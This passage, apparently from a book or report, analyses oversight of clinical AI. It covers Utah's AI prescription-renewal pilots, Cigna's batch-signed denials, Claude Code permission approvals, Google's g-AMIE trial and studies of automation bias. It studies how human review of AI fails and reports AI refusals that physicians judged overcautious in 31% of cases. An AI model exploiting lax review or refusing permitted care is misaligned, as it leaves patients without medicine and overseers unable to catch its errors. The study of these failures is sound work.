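The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, although Schedule B included a promise to share the AI's results with the board. On April 20, 2026, eleven board members signed the letter urging the state to suspend the program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

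The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the AI would not leave phase one until it had shown consistent safety. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained in a footnote that the board had acted outside a public meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board met in public on May 21 and ratified its letter unanimously, even though two public members explained why they had not signed it. The board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

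The state had the better argument about April, because a physician was reading every renewal and a suspension would have protected few patients. But the board was objecting to a system that would later renew prescriptions without that physician, and the state answered that objection only by promising future evidence.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considers more fully whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. The office concedes that records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers, but argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering clinicians approve them from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have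 no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut many of them out. The office therefore recommends that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video visit, but let them decline.

Two of the office's reasons are weaker than they look. The first is that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, but that review will end with phase one, while the freedom to decline would continue. The second is that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood tests, and the memo itself proposes a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

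The memo's proposals for individual drugs are closer to entrustment. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about 90 days. By July the state had removed several drugs, according to the Associated Press, but the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports only one removal.

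### What the first nine months produced

Doctronic's application relied on a study that tested diagnosis but not refills. Company scientists compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them. Eric Bressman, who wants AI to earn a license as clinicians do, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. A residency committee would make the same complaint, because a resident's skill at diagnosing coughs is weak evidence that she can manage long-term blood thinners.

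The first results on refills came out in May. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The score rose from 91% to 97% partly because of the method. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had queried, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. If both physicians had queried 9% of cases at random, the combined score would have been over 99%, however good or bad the AI was. In the actual result, neither physician endorsed about 3% of renewals, which is far more than chance would produce, so the queries probably point to real problems in some of the cases.

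Later figures come from the company's reports to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22. Nonalgorithmic recounts that Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If the physicians reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, those 13 are more than 2% of the total, roughly in line with the May figures.

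The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, but only about a quarter of the requests were completed. Many requests probably ended before the AI reached a clinical decision, for instance because the drug was not on the list.

Doctronic says publicly that its results show no adverse events. In phase one, this is evidence about the AI and a physician working together. If the AI wrongly renews a blood thinner and the physician stops it, the patient isn't harmed and no adverse event is recorded. The results therefore can't show what the AI would do alone, which the state needs to know before phase two. The 13 flags are better evidence of this. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state, which has not appointed an official auditor.

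The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's own account from about three months in, is fairly reassuring. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated all the disagreements at or below "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had put off most measurements of benefit until later phases.

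The AI also seems to ask for help too often, which would be a good sign in a first-year resident. When it declined to renew, physicians thought it "overly cautious" 31% of the time.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a share p of renewals. The chance that n renewals in a row contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time:

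**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large**

The figure of 300 error-free cases in the discussion of licensing examinations comes from this rule. The table applies the rule to the different readings of the Utah plan.

| Reviewed cases, none with a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (one class, if 250 cases are spread evenly over nine) | 10% | 10,000 |
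| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 350 (phase one and a 10% sample of phase two) | 0.85% | 850 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two in full) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine classes) | 0.13% | 130 |

The true rate may well be far below these limits, but a phase one with no serious errors would be weak evidence of whether it is. If the AI made a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals, it would still have a 78% chance of completing 250 cases without a serious error, and a 29% chance of completing 1,250.

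The dispute over how to count the 250 therefore matters. If physicians review 250 cases in total, a drug class with an even share gets 28, and the AI could be wrong in one blood thinner case in ten without anyone having good reason to suspect it. Reviewing 250 cases in each class lowers that possible error rate to 1.2%. It is also much closer to ten Cate's method, which requires a separate record for each kind of work.

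All of these figures depend on the reviewing physicians noticing every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double, to 2.4% after phase one and 0.48% after phase two. The figures also depend on later patients resembling the early ones. The AI office acknowledges in its memo that nobody knows how the people who sign up differ from other patients. Early users may be unusually healthy and comfortable with technology, or they may be people who couldn't get an appointment.

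Whether 0.24% would be good enough depends on how often physicians make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. The state has not published a figure for this, and according to its memo, national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. Without knowing physicians' error rate, the office could complete all three phases and still not know whether the AI had made renewals safer.

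### Agreement with physicians and harm to patients

The pilot's main measure of the AI is how often physicians agree with it. Agreement can be measured immediately, while harm from a bad renewal may take months to appear, and the company may never learn of it. But a dangerous system can still have a high rate of agreement. Suppose 97 of every 100 renewal requests should be approved. A program that approved every request without reading it would agree with a perfect physician 97% of the time, but it would also approve the three requests that should be refused.

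The physician and the AI can also make the same mistake, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner has black stools, a sign of bleeding, and doesn't think to mention them, the AI will approve the refill and the physician will probably agree, which raises the agreement rate despite the error. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, make this point about the escalation rules: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, made a similar point at the May meeting about patients who leave out part of their history.

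Utah's second pilot relies even more explicitly on physicians agreeing with the AI. It lets a company called Legion use AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. The chatbot must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows at most 4 disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most 9. Monthly reviews of random samples follow.

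A numerical threshold is an improvement on Doctronic's agreement because the company can't argue afterwards about what counts as passing. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail it. But 4 disagreements in 250 cases are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, so an AI could pass at 98% when its true agreement rate is only about 96.4%.

The 98% threshold may also reward lenient review. The state's slides report that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful physicians agree on about nine renewals in ten, an AI can reach 98% only if its cases are easier or its reviewers are more lenient. Legion's cases may well be easier, because its list is narrower. But a company that needs 98% benefits from reviewers who rarely object, and the agreement rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

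Doctronic rates how serious each disagreement is, which helps with part of this, since one missed bleed matters more than several disagreements about a 60-day supply. A stronger test would follow patients after the renewal and compare their hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renewed through their own doctors. It would need thousands of patients, because serious harm is rare, and a common way to record near misses. Slides from the State of Utah on AI in clinical medicine list the lack of a common way to record them as a regulatory gap.

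### What an update does to the evidence

Utah is expanding the experiment quickly. Bruce reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The AI office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 new proposals. One long-term idea in the office's slides is a "digital residency", in which an AI would practice under state monitoring as part of earning a license.

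A doctor who finishes residency is the same person her supervisors watched. She changes during those years, but mostly in ways that leave their earlier observations useful. Learning about a new drug interaction, for example, doesn't make her worse at reading a thyroid test. If her work slips, perhaps after a long illness, she will probably know it, and colleagues who see her every day may notice.

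An AI system can keep its name while the company replaces the underlying model, rewrites its instructions or moves the threshold at which it calls a physician. Any of these changes can affect cases unrelated to the reason for the update. In ordinary software, fixing one fault often creates another, so programmers rerun their old tests after each change. Side effects are harder to predict with a language model because no one can read through it and list the decisions that will change.

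In Part 3D of Schedule B, Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly update its guidelines and safety settings. The plan doesn't require the updated system to return to an earlier phase. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that physicians have found many of the AI's refusals too cautious.

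On the May figures, such tuning would affect many patients. The AI declined 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals overcautious, or about 9 in every 100 cases. If the company tuned the AI to approve exactly these, it would approve 81 cases in 100 instead of 72. One approval in nine would then be new, and these would be the borderline cases, where a mistake is most likely. The change might still be right, since unnecessary refusals leave people without their medicine, but the record from phase one would contain no approvals of this kind by the AI.

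A strict rule would restart phase one after every significant update. The pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month. At that rate, a single version would need almost four months to complete 250 renewals and more than a year and a half to complete 1,250. A company that made a significant update every month would never get a version through phase one.

A test that takes less work is to run the new version on cases physicians have already reviewed, and have them look at every case where its decision differs from the old version's. This could expose a bad update within a day, and hospitals can't do the same with a resident. But it tests only the decision at the end of the conversation. The new version might have asked the patient different questions, and the old transcripts don't contain the answers to those.

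## Case-by-case sign-off and how it becomes a rubber stamp

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This rule ensures only that the physician signs, whether after ten minutes with the record or after half a second. Many plans for supervising AI begin with a similar rule because it is easy to write and seems to ensure that someone has checked the work.

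### What goes into a sign-off

A sign-off is a supervisor's formal approval of a single piece of work. How many errors she can catch depends on what she sees, how much time she has, what she can change and what the system records. Google's interviewing system, g-AMIE, is a good example because Vedadi and colleagues describe its review screen in detail.

The AI interviews the patient by text chat, and the overseeing physician later opens the case in a "clinician cockpit". She sees the full transcript, a draft message to the patient, and a note with the four usual parts (what the patient reports, objective findings, the assessment and the plan). She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

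The transcript lets her check the note against what the patient wrote. If the note records no chest pain, she can see whether the patient mentioned any. A supervisor who sees only the note can judge whether it is plausible, but wrong notes are often plausible, as the Arizona assistant's record of a pulled muscle probably was.

The supervisor's final choice is more limited. Physicians who used the cockpit said in interviews that they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. If a supervisor with a small doubt can only approve the message or order a new consultation, she will probably approve it fairly often.

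The trial also kept each draft alongside the edited version so other physicians could judge whether the changes had helped. Many medical records show little more than who signed and when. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the supervisor rewrote half the note or signed it unread.

### Approving before the act and countersigning after it

Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. It also makes every patient wait, including the great majority whose care was fine, so a busy practice always has a reason to hurry the supervisor.

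Countersigning afterwards avoids the wait. The reviewer may also know more by then, because the blood results are back or the patient has returned with a worse leg. That makes her more likely to notice a mistake, though it may be too late to correct it.

Some states require physicians to countersign a fixed share of charts. Suppose the share is 10% and a nurse practitioner sees 20 patients a day. Over ten working days, the physician must review 20 of her 200 charts. This takes 100 minutes at five minutes per chart, or just over three minutes at ten seconds per chart. The physician complies either way, because the rule sets the share of work under review (*v*) but not how carefully it is read. Unless someone picks the charts at random, the difficult cases may also never be among the 20.

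Mo is a French medical chatbot from the company Alan. As Vedadi and colleagues describe it, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and at the end reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Patients opt in, and the service excludes high-risk conversations. This is close supervision with real patients, but a doctor has to be available throughout the conversation. Google's researchers separated the patient interview from the doctor's review to remove that constraint.

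Many written agreements between physicians and nurse practitioners involve much less contact than this. Lesaca summarizes qualitative research in which physicians describe supervisory relationships that exist mainly to satisfy regulators, billing rules or an institution. Often nobody has spelled out when the nurse practitioner should call or what the physician should check. Lesaca gives no figures, so we can't tell from his account how common such agreements are. He adds that many nurse practitioners who could legally work alone keep a collaborating physician anyway, typically to share risk and gain legitimacy, so an agreement can evidently be worth having for reasons unrelated to catching errors.

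### Telling a rubber stamp from a real review

Rubber-stamping is signing off without a review that could have led to a different answer. A physician who reads 1,000 sound records and approves them all is not rubber-stamping, because the review could have caught a faulty one. Signing the same records unread would be rubber-stamping, even though the patients would fare exactly the same.

This is why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself. If we ignore false alarms, the share of cases a reviewer rejects is e × d. Compare two hypothetical reviewers:

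| | Supervisee's error rate (e) | Errors the reviewer notices (d) | Approval rate | Errors approved per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good supervisee | 0.5% | 90% | 99.55% | 0.5 |
| Careless reviewer, poor supervisee | 10% | 10% | 99% | 90 |

The careless reviewer has the lower approval rate but lets through 180 times as many errors. An inspector who looked only at approval rates would therefore investigate the more careful reviewer.

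Time per case is more useful, but only for detecting inadequate review. Nobody can read a two-page record in two seconds, so a log full of two-second approvals is close to proof that the reviewer didn't read the records. Five-minute approvals show only that each record was open for five minutes, and the reviewer may have been doing something else. If an employer sets a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the window open.

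Edits are better evidence of attention than a signature, since a supervisor who changes a dose has presumably read it. But she may fix the wording and miss an error in the diagnosis, and when the work is good there may be nothing to change.

The most direct way to measure *d* is to seed the work with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate for one person, since a reviewer who catches 10 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. But 20 are enough to identify the worst reviewers, because someone who misses all of them very probably catches fewer than 15% of such errors. The seeded errors also have to resemble those the supervisee really makes, and in a working clinic someone has to remove them before they affect a patient.

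### Cigna's batches of denials

The best-documented accusation of rubber-stamping in American health care is against the insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system Cigna had used for more than a decade. The software compares the diagnosis code on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the code isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, to sign the denial.

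Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, defended it as efficient and confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

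One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test because of persistent bone pain. The test found the vitamin D deficiency that the doctor had suspected. On appeal, a second medical director upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

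Cigna (2023) said the coverage misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a longer reply, Cigna says PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims it reviews automatically, and runs only after the patient has had the treatment. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code. The company also says the system is simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that it isn't AI. Human review became cursory here without a persuasive machine misleading anyone.

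The 94% figure describes what the software did before any doctor was involved, so it doesn't refute the accusation, which is about the other 6%.

Cigna gave its fullest account of the doctors' work in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a California lawsuit. The company states there that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before they approved a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure.

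The monthly counts limit how long each review could have taken, regardless of the disputed average. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February of 2022. If she worked forty eight-hour days in those months and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each claim. Spending a minute on each would have taken about a year of full-time work. Ten seconds isn't enough to open a patient's file and decide whether he needed the test, though it might be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, which the software had already established.

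Cost helps explain why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nerves to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid for the test without reviewing the claims. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A real review would have cost more than that, so Cigna's choice was whether to deny or pay the claims without reading them. If a regulator had enforced a genuine review, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying.

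### What the court has decided

The California plaintiffs sued in 2023 and want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The plaintiffs' health plan required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they were the ones using the software. Drozd replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

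This is close to a legal definition of rubber-stamping, but it comes from a preliminary ruling, when a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs' claims are plausible, not whether they are true. The surviving claims are breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and unfair competition under California law. For the unfair competition claim, the plaintiffs also rely on a statute that reserves such decisions for licensed clinicians. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, their insurance claims had not gone through PxDx.

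A fourth named plaintiff left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of the whole class, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar class action in Connecticut is using much of the same evidence. If either case reaches trial, a court may have to decide how much examination a required medical review involves.

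### Permission requests from AI agents

Software developers now sign off on a machine's work many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

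Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be right. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts a larger task. They may find more to dislike in a plan because plans are partly a matter of taste. They may also read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and concern something they care about. Many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether, as a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

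Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test, which avoids the problem with approval rates. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the displayed text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because the underlying request hadn't changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

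People working on their own code would have more to lose and might do better. But a reviewer who catches one clear danger in seven provides little check, and the decline over a session suggests that the requests themselves wear people down. A physician with a long queue of AI drafts is in a similar position, although she has more training and more at stake.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. A second reviewer is most valuable when she catches what the first one misses, but the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes the agent makes to live systems.

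### The g-AMIE trial

The overseeing physicians in Google's trial were much more attentive than the testers, which makes their results more interesting. Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times by text chat, once with the AI, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of independent practice. Each human group had 20 clinicians. All three kinds of interviewer were barred from giving individual medical advice, and each wrote the note and drafted the message.

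Twenty more experienced physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They didn't know whether an AI or a person had done the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Independent physicians who had the correct answers then rated the notes before and after the edits.

| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
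|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Supervisor saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55% | 45% | 58.3% |
| Supervisor's edits failed to improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |
| Final consultation rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

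The supervisors approved 93.3% of the AI's messages. Their edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases, left 43 about the same and made 13 (21.7%) worse. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in twenty. For the two human groups, edits generally improved the diagnoses.

The supervisors read the cases, found the work demanding and judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed clinically significant changes. Their approval rate was still high. The trial shows that sign-off can fail even when it isn't a rubber stamp, because a supervisor can do a real review without improving the patient's diagnosis.

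Several explanations are possible. The researchers mention regression toward the mean, since almost any change to a very good draft is more likely to lower its score than raise it. The supervisors had no training in the task, and some of their edits served purposes the raters weren't scoring, such as billing. Doctors also disagree with each other, so some of the 13 worse diagnoses may have looked worse only to the person rating them. But the independent physicians also concluded that the supervisors had failed to edit the AI's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and differences of opinion probably don't explain all of those.

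The edits did help in some places. The AI's notes contained invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, against 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the physicians. In one case the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The researchers found that supervisors could consistently correct such details. Supervisors also improved the AI's follow-up recommendations, but their changes to its choice of tests generally made the choice worse. They seem to have done better when they could check a statement against the transcript than when they replaced the AI's clinical judgment with their own.

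Reviewing one of the AI's cases took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a human clinician's case, probably because the AI's notes were much longer. A physician who relied on this kind of sign-off could handle about 1.7 times as many patients, far fewer than the thousands of extra patients that Doctronic's co-founder has in mind. To handle thousands more, physicians would have to stop reviewing most cases or review them much faster.

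These results come from actors, typed conversations and scenarios with known answers. A real patient may be frightened or vague, or leave out an important detail, and the AI's advantage might shrink. The supervisor's might shrink too, because she relies on the same conversation. The trial used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the AI would probably get a larger share of diagnoses right today. Supervisors would then have fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that they could change for the worse.

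### Sign-off when the supervisee is the better judge

Medical supervision normally assumes that the supervisor knows more. An attending physician may overrule a first-year resident because the attending is usually right when they disagree. If she supervises an AI that is right more often than she is, overruling it can hurt patients.

Suppose the AI diagnoses 49 of 60 cases correctly, as in the trial, and a reviewer changes one in ten of the correct diagnoses to a wrong one. That harms about 5 patients, so she has to fix about 5 of the 11 wrong diagnoses to break even. She could be a good doctor by any ordinary standard and still make the results worse.

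Human review can still be useful. Averages don't show the cases in which the AI fails badly, and a physician may catch a fatal dose even if her opinion on the most likely diagnosis adds nothing. She may also have information the AI lacks, such as that this patient never takes his tablets. An error by the AI could recur in thousands of conversations, so a reviewer who notices it once can help many other patients.

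These are reasons to ask the supervisor narrower questions than whether she approves. She could check the note's facts against the transcript, look for a short list of dangers, and add what she knows about the patient. If she disagrees with the diagnosis, she could send the case to a second physician or have the patient asked another question, without overwriting the draft. This would keep her from replacing good answers with worse ones, but it would take time. The supervisors in Google's trial saw a clinically significant reason to edit the AI's message in 45% of cases. If even half of those went to a second physician, nearly a quarter of patients would need two doctors, and much of the time the AI saved would be lost.

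## When supervisors defer to the machine: automation bias

A supervisor shows automation bias when she reads the whole record, thinks about it, and still settles on the machine's wrong answer because she saw that answer first. This lowers *d*, the chance that she notices an error in a case she has reviewed. Time stamps can show that a doctor never opened a patient's file, as former Cigna employees say happened there, but nothing in a supervisor's log would show automation bias.

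*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two types of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. Suppose an AI had seen the man with the swollen calf. The physician makes an error of commission if the AI's note says "pulled muscle" and she agrees despite the swelling. She makes an error of omission if the AI lists warnings by patient, shows none for him, and she takes this as reassurance. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because the screen shows her nothing to disagree with.

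### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on errors of commission in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

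| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of each gap may be due to correct suggestions helping readers, since the table has no column for reading without a suggestion. The readings also had no consequences for patients, unlike those in an older study of electrocardiograms that *Black Box Warning* cites. In that study, clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

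Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of omission errors in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors. In a larger Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it. Some of those results would have changed on any second reading, because radiologists don't always judge the same mammogram the same way.

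Yet AI helps breast screening overall. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, also covered in Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Radiologists with AI support can overlook more of the cancers that the AI misses and still find more in total.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for supervision. A physician is right in 75% of cases when she works alone, in 85% when she sees correct AI advice, and in 45% when she sees wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, her overall accuracy with it is

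**0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 45% = 83%**

The AI improves her overall accuracy, and would continue to as long as it was wrong in less than a quarter of cases. But the state may be relying on her to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI is wrong, she gets only 45% of cases right. She would have got 75% of them right without seeing its answer, assuming those cases are no harder than the rest. A trial that reports only overall accuracy can show that the AI is useful, but not whether it is well supervised.

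### Why careful reviewers go along

One mechanism is anchoring, in which a person's judgment shifts toward the first answer she sees. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a diagnosis attached, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. Physicians did much worse on the cases with wrong advice. The researchers suggest that a ready-made diagnosis leads physicians to look for features that fit it. They also point out that a doctor usually looks at a case herself before asking a colleague, whereas software can show her its answer before she starts.

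Rare errors are a second problem. A reviewer who has read 200 good drafts can reasonably expect the next one to be good. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study suggests how much expectation matters. Radiologists had found 61% of the cancers in a set of mammograms during ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a study where half the women had cancer, they found 81%, though they probably also raised more false alarms.

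If reviewers treat AI errors as radiologists treat cancers, *d* will fall as the AI improves. This complicates a common criticism of the experiments, made by Sánchez about Dratsch's 12 errors in 40, that they plant far too many errors. A real system would mislead radiologists in fewer cases because it would be wrong less often. But the radiologists in the experiment had 12 chances to learn that the suggestions were unreliable, and a supervisor who sees one error a month may be less alert. Experience with a system does not necessarily correct this. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

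Tiredness and hurry probably make automation bias worse. In Anthropic's test, the programmers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, one of which put clinicians under time pressure. These clinicians did worse alone, but with AI they matched colleagues who had no time limit, because they relied on it more. That reliance helps when the AI is right, but a hurried clinician has little time to notice when it is wrong.

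Explanations meant to help clinicians notice an AI's errors do not reliably do so. Of 13 studies in the review that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 no effect and 2 a decline. In three studies, clinicians accepted the AI's errors because its explanations were convincing. Sánchez suggests that much depends on how easily someone can check the output. A doctor can look at the spot where software has drawn a box around a possible polyp, but to find the flaw in a language model's fluent argument for a diagnosis, she has to redo most of the diagnostic reasoning. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but if it is right, language models are among the harder systems to supervise.

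### Trials with language models

The clearest trial of wrong advice from a language model took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use them, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

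Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because the second group received it in only three of six cases. If that group did as well as the first on the other three, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

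The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the physicians would have made the same mistakes alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, most of them hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only about half, so the researchers could compare doctors who saw a wrong suggestion with doctors who didn't know the AI had made one.

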